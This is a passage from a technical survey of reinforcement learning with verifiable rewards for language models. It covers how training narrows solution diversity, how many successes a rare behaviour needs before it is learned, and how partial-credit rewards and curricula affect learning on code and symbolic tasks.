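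Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it accounts for the narrowing but not for the gains. They trained the model on coin-flip rewards with and without clipping, using 16 attempts per problem. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. But accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected only about one token in a thousand, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping made.

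Unclipped training on random rewards also improved a model outside the Qwen-Math family. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply, so clipping still helped keep training stable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when the training problems were harder.

To explain which models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the correct attempts' advantage a random reward destroys. If n of the G attempts are correct, the expected loss is

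n(G − n)/G

For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Strong models therefore lose less, and their training is steadier. However, the formula also gives the total advantage that the correct attempts would get from an accurate grader, so a random reward removes the whole signal on average. The calculation therefore does not by itself explain why accuracy rises. Other researchers cited by Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to memorised test problems or to flaws in the evaluation. The cause remains unsettled, and a higher score after RLVR is not enough to show that the model learned from its grader.

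### Where the alternatives disappear

A model might stop producing a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it no longer starts it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these cases using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one solution starts by multiplying 4 by 7 and another by multiplying 4 by 9. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li could measure coverage, the share of valid solutions that appeared in 320 attempts.

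They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 new puzzles.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training widened the range of solutions at first and then narrowed it. Coverage fell by 67% from step 50 to step 275, though the starting model had covered even less, mainly because fewer than 3% of its responses were in a valid format. In a separate series of models trained with GRPO, coverage fell by 43% between steps 25 and 450.

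The losses extended beyond hard puzzles. Between steps 50 and 275, the PPO model's coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6% on the 58 puzzles it could solve at both steps. It could no longer solve another 33 puzzles, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

Zhou and Li call the first number and operator of a solution its entrance. They measured how training changed the probability of valid solutions written out in advance. Between steps 25 and 275, the log-probability of tokens up to the first operator fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token, making a token about 90 times less likely. For later tokens, it fell by only 0.28 nats per token, a factor of about 1.3.

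They then supplied the opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. At step 275, the model completed a valid solution with the chosen opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to find the opening on its own. At step 50, it had completed only 11.3% when given the opening, so it had become better at finishing these solutions, even though by step 275 it rarely started them on its own.

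The clearest evidence comes from 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. Given one of these openings, the later model completed a valid solution 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier one (47.5%). The later model could still complete these solutions but no longer started them on its own, so further training could not reward them.

Completing a Countdown solution is easy because only 6 to 10 tokens follow the opening. Zhou and Li also tested the trained models on longer mathematics problems, giving them a first calculation that only the starting model had produced. They then reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500.

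In one GSM8K problem, a man ends up with 110 cookies and the question is how many he baked last year. The starting model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The version trained with reinforcement learning never did so in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up the same algebraic equation. Both models could solve the problem, so losing the other approach did no harm here, but it would matter on a problem where setting up the equation doesn't lead to the answer.

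The narrowing can begin with the first token of a response. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the most likely first token became steadily more likely during training. The choice of first token affected the rest of the response but had little to do with whether the answer was correct. Much as in the two-strategy example, one option can take over without being better.

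Raising the sampling temperature recovers only part of what is lost. In the earlier comparison by Yue and colleagues, a trained model sampled at a higher temperature still solved fewer problems than its base model at high k. When Zhou and Li raised the temperature of the step-275 model from 0.7 to 1.0, coverage rose only from 11.1% to 12.7%, and pass@1 fell from 27.8% to 26.4%. If an opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the only alternative has the rest, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the opening's probability to about 1 in 470. The opening is still rare, and every later token also becomes more random.

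### When fine-tuning has already narrowed the model

Reinforcement learning starts from whatever distribution of outputs earlier training has left. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions first, then start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, ICML 2026 workshop) shows how this rule can fail. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint with 400 steps of GRPO, tested it on 40 HumanEval+ problems, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

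| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 before GRPO did worst afterwards. The peak scores exaggerate the difference because they use only 20 attempts per problem and come from the highest-scoring point in each run. The final column uses 128 attempts and shows a 9-point gap between the best and worst checkpoints. Before GRPO, all five could solve about 90% of the problems within 64 attempts, so they differed little in which problems they could solve at all.

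Aphale and Liu argue that the narrowest model produced nearly identical attempts, which left GRPO with nothing to compare. In one run, its pass@1 fell to 2.0% by step 200, far below the 8.3% at which half of all groups of eight attempts contain no success. The shortage of successes explains why the model struggled to recover, but less clearly why its success rate fell so far. Neither adding a KL penalty during GRPO nor label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, solved the problem.

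The same procedure did not harm DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in this way. The model solved 35 to 41% of the problems on the first attempt before GRPO, so most of its groups contained both successes and failures. Its peak pass@10 stayed between 86% and 89% regardless of how long the fine-tuning had lasted.

Fine-tuning can also widen the range of solutions a model produces. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles, varying the number of worked solutions per puzzle. Coverage on new puzzles was 47.1% after training with one solution per puzzle and 76.6% with eight.

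Reinforcement learning can leave the variety in a model's attempts largely intact. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in responses to six sets of mathematics problems. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR directly from its base, entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats. In OLMo-3 7B, which went through fine-tuning and preference tuning before RLVR, entropy was 1.19 nats after fine-tuning and 1.14 at the end of training, while pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%. The two models differ in data, training recipe and order of stages, so the comparison does not show which difference preserved the variety.

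## How many successes a rare behaviour needs before it is learned

A single success changes a model only slightly, and updates that reinforce more common behaviour can undo the change. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used their locked-chest puzzles to measure how many successes a rare behaviour needs before reinforcement learning makes it common. They generated all the pre-training text themselves, so they knew exactly how often the behaviour appeared in it.

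### The key and the hammer

In each puzzle, obstacles block the exit of a room and two tools lie beside each obstacle. The model earns a reward of 1 if it leaves within a step limit and 0 otherwise. The games include nine tested rules and 30 filler rules. On 95% of chests, the key works four times in five and the hammer never works. On the other 5%, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the model cannot tell bad luck from a changed lock.

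After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The probability π that the hammer will work is 21% after the key fails once, 57% after it fails twice and 87% after it fails three times. When only one try remains, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The key is therefore the better choice after one failure, at 63% against 21%, and the hammer is better after two, at 57% against 35%. The best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

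For each version of the pre-training text, a scripted player produced 9 million games, and a model with 10.7 million parameters trained on them for one pass. In the standard version, the player switched tools with probability π(k). The models learned nearly the same behaviour, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%. Although most rewarded games used the key, reinforcement learning did not make the models keep using it despite repeated failures.

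To make switching rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter in the later training. The share of these games determined how often the text showed a switch after two failures, from 1 decision in 23 down to 1 in 23,000. They trained ten models at each of seven levels of rarity, using GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. Each model had three runs on the standard budget, one each with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts. At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. None of the 90 runs at 1 in 232 or rarer did.

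### Counting successful groups

On a changed chest, a group pushes the model towards the hammer only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Let qᵢ be the starting model's chance, on problem i, of switching after two or three failures and then winning. By the same reasoning as in the mixed-group formula, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N. If each problem appears r times during the run, the expected number of successful groups is

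D = Σᵢ r (1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N)

All of these quantities are available before training starts. Problems with an unchanged lock add nothing, because the hammer never works on them.

Suppose q is 1% on every changed chest. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of four has 25,600 groups, of which about 1,280 involve a changed chest. Each of those 1,280 has a 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% chance of containing at least one success, so D is about 50.

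Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted the following relation to 400 runs:

P(the run learns to switch) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

A rare behaviour has an even chance of being learned when the expected number of successful groups is about 35, a one-in-ten chance when it is 10, and a nine-in-ten chance when it is 80. The next table continues the example with q = 1% and the same total number of attempts.

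| Group size | Groups on changed chests | Chance that a group contains a success | Expected successful groups | Predicted chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 3.9% | 50 | 69% |
| 16 | 320 | 14.9% | 48 | 66% |
| 64 | 80 | 47.4% | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 20 | 92.4% | 18 | 23% |

Each row has the same expected number of winning attempts, about 51, so the rows would not differ if only that number mattered. Large groups do worse because several wins fall in the same group, where a second win adds little to the update's direction after the first. With groups of 256, the run includes only 20 changed chests, so D cannot exceed 20 however often the model tries the hammer.

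The experiments showed the same pattern. At the most frequent level, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4 and 16 each, but only 3 of 10 with groups of 64 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. This seems to conflict with the usual advice to draw more attempts at hard problems. A larger group makes a success on any one problem more likely, but on a fixed budget it also means fewer groups.

### Repeated problems and restarts

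Repeating a problem gives the model another group of attempts, and so another chance to succeed. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed models 400 problems eight times each, with groups of 256 attempts, all 10 runs learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 without the repeats. Those runs also had eight times as many attempts. A second test kept the number of groups fixed, with four attempts in each, and varied how often each problem appeared.

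| Times each problem appeared | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that learned to switch, of 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The formula predicted about 6 in every case. It uses the starting model's success rate, but practice raises that rate during the run. When each problem appeared eight times, the chance of a winning switch grew sixfold on those problems in the first 100 steps and 2.5-fold on problems outside the training set. Without repeats, the chance on problems outside the training set fell to 0.7 times its starting value. D is therefore a lower bound for runs with repeats.

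Restarting from the original model has the opposite effect. The fitted relation can be rewritten as

P = 1 − exp(−0.0032 D^1.5)

Because the exponent is greater than 1, successes help more when they accumulate in one run. A single run with D = 80 has a 90% chance of learning to switch, compared with a 56% chance that at least one of eight separate runs with D = 10 does. The measured loss from splitting was larger. When the same budget was split across one, two, four or eight runs from the starting model, the behaviour appeared at least once for 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 seeds, respectively. When unsuccessful runs were continued, 21 of 30 learned to switch.

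The formula also accounts for the earlier result that a larger budget made the 1-in-232 switch learnable. It predicted 15.1 successes in those 20 runs, and there were 15. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the standard budget for even odds.

### Nine rules or none

Of the 210 runs in the rarity experiment, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Whether the model improved on a rule depended on whether the run as a whole had enough successes. How often the model had tried the other tool for that rule was a poor predictor of improvement.

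The likely reason is that the habit of trying the other tool helps with every rule, so a success with the hammer on a chest would strengthen the same part of the network that handles a torch and an ice wall. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not looked inside the models to check it.

Near the threshold, whether a model learns a rare behaviour depends on chance. The same starting model could learn to switch with one group size and fail with another, so a single failed run is weak evidence that the model cannot learn the behaviour.

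### Limits of the threshold

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways and reran the main tests, for 910 runs in all. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of successful attempts or of problems solved. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. Model size, from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference to that number.

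Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation raised the number of successes needed by about half. This is surprising because the same division sped up learning on the hardest problems in Bay and Yearick's simulation. However, that simulation treated each problem separately, while the puzzle models shared parameters across problems.

The tests covered only GRPO and one kind of behaviour, in a language of 108 words. A formula for all the recipes failed to predict results for lower learning rates or other model sizes when it was fitted without those runs. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model, but could not train it on them. It won only 60% of the games with unchanged rules, mostly because it gave invalid commands.

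The count would be hard to apply to such a model for another reason. The puzzles list every valid action, so the researchers could calculate the chance of a switch even when it was 1 in 100,000. But a line of reasoning in ordinary language can be worded in countless ways, and someone would have to know which line of reasoning to look for before training began.

### The first success on a hard problem

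Zhu and colleagues, in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs in a pre-trained model's failed attempts that a first success was near. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem at each step. For each problem x they recorded the time to first positive:

TTFP(x) = the first step t at which at least one attempt at x succeeds

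They then compared failed attempts at problems the model soon solved with failed attempts at problems it did not. The difference lay in where the model was uncertain. At each token, they took exp(H), where H is the entropy over the 20 most likely next tokens. This works as an effective number of choices: 1 if the model is certain and 2 if it is evenly split between two tokens. Their measure is a ratio:

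d = (average of exp(H) over the first 20% of the response) / (average of exp(H) over the whole response)

If uncertainty averages 3 over the first fifth of a response and 1.5 over the rest, the overall average is 1.8 and d is 3/1.8, or about 1.67. A response with the same uncertainty throughout has d = 1. Failed attempts at problems the model was about to solve tended to have higher d.

Early uncertainty may partly mark problems that the model could already solve now and then, so its link to breakthroughs does not show that it causes them. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 47% chance of yielding at least one success in 64 attempts, so it can move between "unsolved" and "solved" without any change in the model. Zhu and colleagues restarted training several times from one checkpoint and compared two versions of the subsequent training. In the version with more early uncertainty,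 an average of 120 training problems gained a first success, but 116 others went from solved to unsolved. In the other version, the averages were about 118 and 103.

A smaller check on code found a similar but weak signal. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for five steps on 512 LiveCodeBench problems. Between one step and the next, unsolved problems gained a first success in 83 cases and stayed unsolved in 550. The ratio averaged 1.099 in the cases that gained a success and 1.071 in those that did not. If one case is picked from each set, the problem about to be solved has the higher ratio about 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. This version of the ratio used entropy directly and compared the first half of the response with the whole, because that split separated the two sets best.

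### Using groups in which every attempt fails

Zhu and colleagues used the ratio in a training method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO). Groups with at least one success get their usual GRPO advantages. In a group with none, NAPO rescales the ratios so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then uses the negative of each rescaled ratio as that attempt's advantage. Four failed attempts with ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 would get advantages of 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −1.

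Attempts that look most like those made just before a first success are penalised most, because an update has more effect where the model is undecided. The size of a typical update at one token depends on 1 − Σ π(v)², where π(v) is the probability the model gives to token v. This quantity is 0.5 for an even split between two tokens and 0.02 for a 99–1 split.

The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Math-Beyond is a benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning can solve problems that base models cannot.

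| Test set | Starting model, pass@1 / pass@256 | GRPO, pass@1 / pass@256 | NAPO, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 28.5% / 100% | 73.5% / 97.5% | 71.4% / 97.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.6% / 73.3% | 28.3% / 70.0% | 29.9% / 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.1% / 40.0% | 13.5% / 46.7% | 12.2% / 53.3% |
| Math-Beyond | 4.3% / 39.8% | 13.4% / 33.7% | 13.5% / 35.9% |

NAPO matched or beat GRPO at pass@256 on all four sets, but its AIME gains were only three problems in one year and two in the other. On Math-Beyond, the most direct test of whether training expands the range of problems a model can solve, both trained models solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the starting model.

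When every failure in such a group received the same penalty, an advantage of −0.1, pass@8 on AIME 2024 was 27 points lower than with NAPO, which would put it well below ordinary GRPO too. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the same trained models four times but did not repeat the training, so they can't say how much the gap depends on the random seed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 from GRPO's 33.3% to 37.8%, but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 13.3%. Zhu and colleagues did not train any model with NAPO on code.

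### Habits in the starting model

A model's general habits also affect how often it succeeds on hard problems. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown puzzles with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

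Gandhi and colleagues looked at four habits in the models' responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Qwen checked and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama rarely did either at any point.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. In a control where filler text of the same length replaced the reasoning, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so longer responses alone did not help. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama had not simply copied right answers.

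In models that had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common and the other two less common, as expected if only the first two helped solve the puzzles. The examples of these habits need not come from the puzzles. Further pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages that contained the habits also brought Llama level with Qwen, while similar pages without them did not.

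### When habits appear without priming

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on simple mathematics problems and found that the habits need not be common at the start. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses with checking or backtracking rose from almost zero to about 50% through reinforcement learning alone. Its pass@k also rose by 13 to 30 points at values of k up to 128. This fits the evidence from the puzzles, because a habit that is almost absent from a test sample can still appear many times in training. With about 8,000 problems and eight attempts at each, a habit present in 0.5% of attempts would appear about 320 times in one pass through the data.

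Accuracy can also improve without these habits changing much. Qwen2.5-7B had them from the start and they barely changed, yet its average score on six test sets rose from 40.3% to 55.2%. The older Mistral-7B never acquired them, but improved from 5.3% to 18.6%.

The best amount of backtracking in the training data depends on the task. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on generated solutions that each contained a fixed number of wrong turns, then applied reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, one wrong turn per solution led to 69.7% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for none and 32.4% for three. On Arc-1D, an easier pattern puzzle, solutions without wrong turns worked best. On Sudoku, a 7-billion-parameter model did best with five wrong turns, reaching 32.1% compared with 11.8% for none. The smaller model's Sudoku results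 jumped between zero and 28.9% as the number changed, so its best setting is uncertain.

Without such fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on Sudoku stalled at an average reward of 0.1, the credit for a correctly formatted answer, so the model was earning nothing for solving puzzles. *Behavior Injection* (2025) found less sensitivity to the amount of fine-tuning, and that how often the examples show a habit matters little once the model has picked it up.

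### Knowing when to use a habit

Making a model show a habit more often does not by itself improve its answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. The base model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per response, and the trained version wrote it about 5.7 times. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at section headings that followed a formula lowered its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 4.5%.

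They then generated responses with the base model, but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" made up about 2%. The trained model's advantage came from many small token choices, each suited to its point in the solution.

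Other evidence points to timing. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found directions in a base model's internal activations that make it check, backtrack or use other reasoning steps. They used the trained model only to decide when to apply each one. This recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model on mathematics tests for models trained with reinforcement learning, but 11% for models distilled from a stronger one, which suggests that distillation had added reasoning steps the base models lacked. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning left the overall amount of backtracking almost unchanged but moved more of it to attempts that ended in a correct answer.

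*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model can learn when to backtrack from its own attempts. It models reasoning as a search for a path through a graph. Demonstrations of the shortest path contain no dead ends, so a model that imitates them gets no practice at backing out of one, and its searches can become exponentially long. A model that trains on its own attempts runs into dead ends and earns a reward when it backs out and reaches the goal. Another model can then learn to backtrack by imitating its search records.

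## How new procedures are built from sampled parts in code and symbolic tasks

If a model never solves a problem, an all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. Training can still reach a solution if the grader rewards partial progress, or if the model learns the separate steps on easier problems and later combines them. Most of the evidence comes from small open models on invented tasks, whose solutions they are unlikely to have seen during pre-training.

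### Learning an invented programming language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a benchmark of families of generated programming problems. One part, Manufactoria, takes its rules from a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks, such as BRRR for one blue mark and three red ones. A program can remove the mark at the front of the tape and branch on its colour, or add a mark at the end. The original game's solutions existed only as images, and Sun and colleagues invented the text syntax and the puzzles, so no model could have read such programs during pre-training.

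In the HAS family, a program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence and reject all others. When the sequence was BRRR, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training, wrote a program that rejected the tape at the first unexpected colour. It accepts BRRR but wrongly rejects RBRRR. After training, the model wrote a program that skips any marks before the first blue one and treats a blue mark that interrupts a partial match as the possible start of a new match. This program accepts both RBRRR and BRBRRR.

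Before training, the model solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 HAS problems and kept 100 for testing. Each GRPO step used 48 problems and 16 attempts at each, with no KL penalty. They compared three rewards.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 attempt in 10,000 passing every test |
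| Share of tests passed as a warm-up, then all-or-nothing | Under 1% of attempts passing every test for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for when a network abruptly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Before the rise, the reward stayed flat for about 345,600 attempts. Even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successes, too few to show on a chart of the average reward but enough to change the model.

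The same pattern appeared in a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on HAS and in the Qwen model trained on REGEX, a related family of problems in which the whole tape must match a repeating pattern. Performance on REGEX collapsed when training continued too long after the rise. On REGEX, where the Qwen model could already solve a few problems, a 100-step warm-up made learning faster and steadier than all-or-nothing reward alone.

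Sun and colleagues also tried to make the jump happen earlier. When they saved successful attempts and added up to three of them to later groups for the same problem, the jump came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly, probably because the saved attempts came from older versions of the model. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue writing also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the failures.

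Practice on other families could replace the warm-up, but only if the families were closely related. After some basic puzzles, one model practised on REGEX and another on COMPR, a family of about equal difficulty in which a program reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. The model that practised on REGEX went on to nearly master HAS, while the other model's score stayed low. REGEX and HAS, unlike COMPR, both involve finding patterns in a tape.

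The warm-up failed on a harder family, PREPEND, which requires adding new marks to the front of the tape. Programs can add marks only at the end, so one solution is to mark the end of the tape, add the new marks, then move every original mark from the front to the back. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, but no attempt passed all the tests.

### Partial credit from unit tests

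A problem usually has many unit tests, and the grader can count how many a program passes. The reward for a program y on problem x is then

r(x, y) = tests passed / total tests

In the BRRR example, the program that rejects at the first unexpected colour is right on tapes that begin with BRRR and on tapes that lack the sequence. It scores higher than a program that crashes, so GRPO can learn from the difference even though both fail overall. But a program that rejects every tape is also right on all tapes that lack the sequence. A model can therefore earn much of this reward without learning to search a tape, which may be why the model stalled on HAS.

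Partial credit can also favour a method that can never pass all the tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe a problem where a program is given a grid of whole numbers and must find, for each cell, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. One program multiplied all the cells together and divided the resulting enormous number by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time.

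The arithmetic is correct for small grids without zeros, but the product grows with the grid. For 100,000 cells with nine digits each, it has up to 900,000 digits, and the program must divide it 100,000 times. Taking remainders before dividing would keep the number small, but the division would then give the wrong answer. A faster program avoids this division. For each cell, it multiplies the product of all earlier cells by the product of all later cells, taking remainders along the way. In the row 2, 3, 4, the answer for the middle cell is 2 × 4 = 8.

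The next table shows an invented group of four attempts at this problem. None passes every test, so an all-or-nothing reward would give them all an advantage of zero.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Advantage with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Enormous product, then division | 84% | +1.67 |
| Products before and after, with an indexing error | 20% | −0.35 |
| Products before and after, with a different indexing error | 20% | −0.35 |
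| Program that crashes | 0% | −0.98 |

Partial credit makes the slow method more likely and the fast one less likely, even though each of the two fast programs needs only a small correction.

Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which no attempt in the group passed every test. DeepSeek-R1 compared each failed program with a correct one and judged whether it needed a small fix or used an unsuitable method. Both kinds appeared for 318 problems, and for 116 of those (36.5%) the best program with an unsuitable method passed more tests than the best fixable one. With different instructions and a second judge model, the share ranged from 28.8% to 37.4%. Their trial updates from these groups hardly changed the probability of a known correct program.

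The mix of tests can distort the reward too. *Beyond Binary* (2026) shows that partial credit favours gains on easy tests over progress on hard ones. If 90 of a problem's 100 tests are easy, passing them earns nine times as much reward as passing the 10 hard ones. The paper proposes a reward that corrects for this and combines it with the overall pass-or-fail result.

Li and colleagues trained three models for 768 steps on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, with 16 attempts per problem. They also tried RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives average scores on 403 newer problems.

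| Starting model and algorithm | All-or-nothing, pass@1 / pass@16 | Partial credit, pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 57.6% | 40.9% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 58.8% | 40.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% / 30.5% | 22.8% / 28.8% |

Partial credit lowered pass@16 by about two points in every case. It sped up early learning in the first GRPO run, but the lead disappeared. A warm-up like the one in DELTA did not help either. When Li and colleagues used partial credit for the first 256 steps and all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512, the DeepSeek model reached 40.6% at pass@1 and 57.8% at pass@16, almost the same as without the warm-up. Giving more weight to harder tests brought no gain.

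The different result in DELTA probably comes from its problems. All HAS problems need the same kind of program, so progress on one helps with the rest, whereas contest problems need many different algorithms, and partial progress on one may not help with another. The contest set also had plenty of hard problems that a warm-up could have made solvable, since 774 of the 3,521 training problems remained unsolved with either reward.

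### Shortcuts in a rewrite grammar

A model can also reach new solutions without partial credit. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed their symbol-rewriting task so they could check every step of a solution. The grammar has 20 letters, and each can expand into one to three fixed strings. For example, t can become ka, k can become csj, and j can become gd. A contraction reverses an expansion by replacing a string with its letter.

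Researchers pre-trained a small Transformer on random chains of expansions and contractions, with one rewrite per line. During reinforcement learning, the model received a word and a target letter and had to reduce the word to that letter within 256 tokens. The reward was 1 if each line continued from the previous one and the last line was the target. The grader did not check whether each rewrite followed the grammar.

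The limit made some problems impossible to solve one contraction at a time. One of the example words, jaocniqgda, reduces to t in five contractions:

jaocniqgda → ciqgda → csgda → csja → ka → t

If only three lines fit, the model has to combine some of them:

jaocniqgda → ciqgda → csja → t

The middle step replaces iq with s and gd with j at the same time, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a parallel contraction. The last step turns csj into k and then ka into t without writing the intermediate line, which they call a macro contraction. The pre-training data contained only single contractions.

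On the two hardest groups of problems, the pre-trained model found no solution in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. Training first made single contractions more reliable. Valid macro and parallel contractions appeared later, and the model then reused them until they became a stable set of shortcuts.

Rejection fine-tuning, with the same problems, group size and KL penalty as GRPO, improved early but then levelled off. The resulting model tried many unusual shortcuts, but many broke the rules of the grammar. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on these invalid steps whenever the whole attempt succeeded, whereas GRPO could penalise them.

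The shortcuts also depended on how contractions were arranged in pre-training. Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the arrangement by weighting every available contraction. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a 25% chance of being the next step, and a weight of 4 gives it a 57% chance. Higher weights produce more contractions and longer runs of them.

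Models pre-trained with low weights never reliably developed shortcuts. To separate the effect of the number of contractions from the effect of seeing them in a row, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a training set with about as many contractions as the set with a weight of 2, but fewer in a row. A model trained on it behaved much like the one with a weight of 1. The model therefore needed examples of one contraction following another, not just many separate contractions.

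This task is hard because of the length limit. The pre-trained model already knew each individual contraction, and with a higher limit it might have solved some of the hard problems step by step. Reinforcement learning taught it to do the same reductions in fewer steps, which is a new procedure but requires no new rule.

### Boolean circuits with Qwen3-4B

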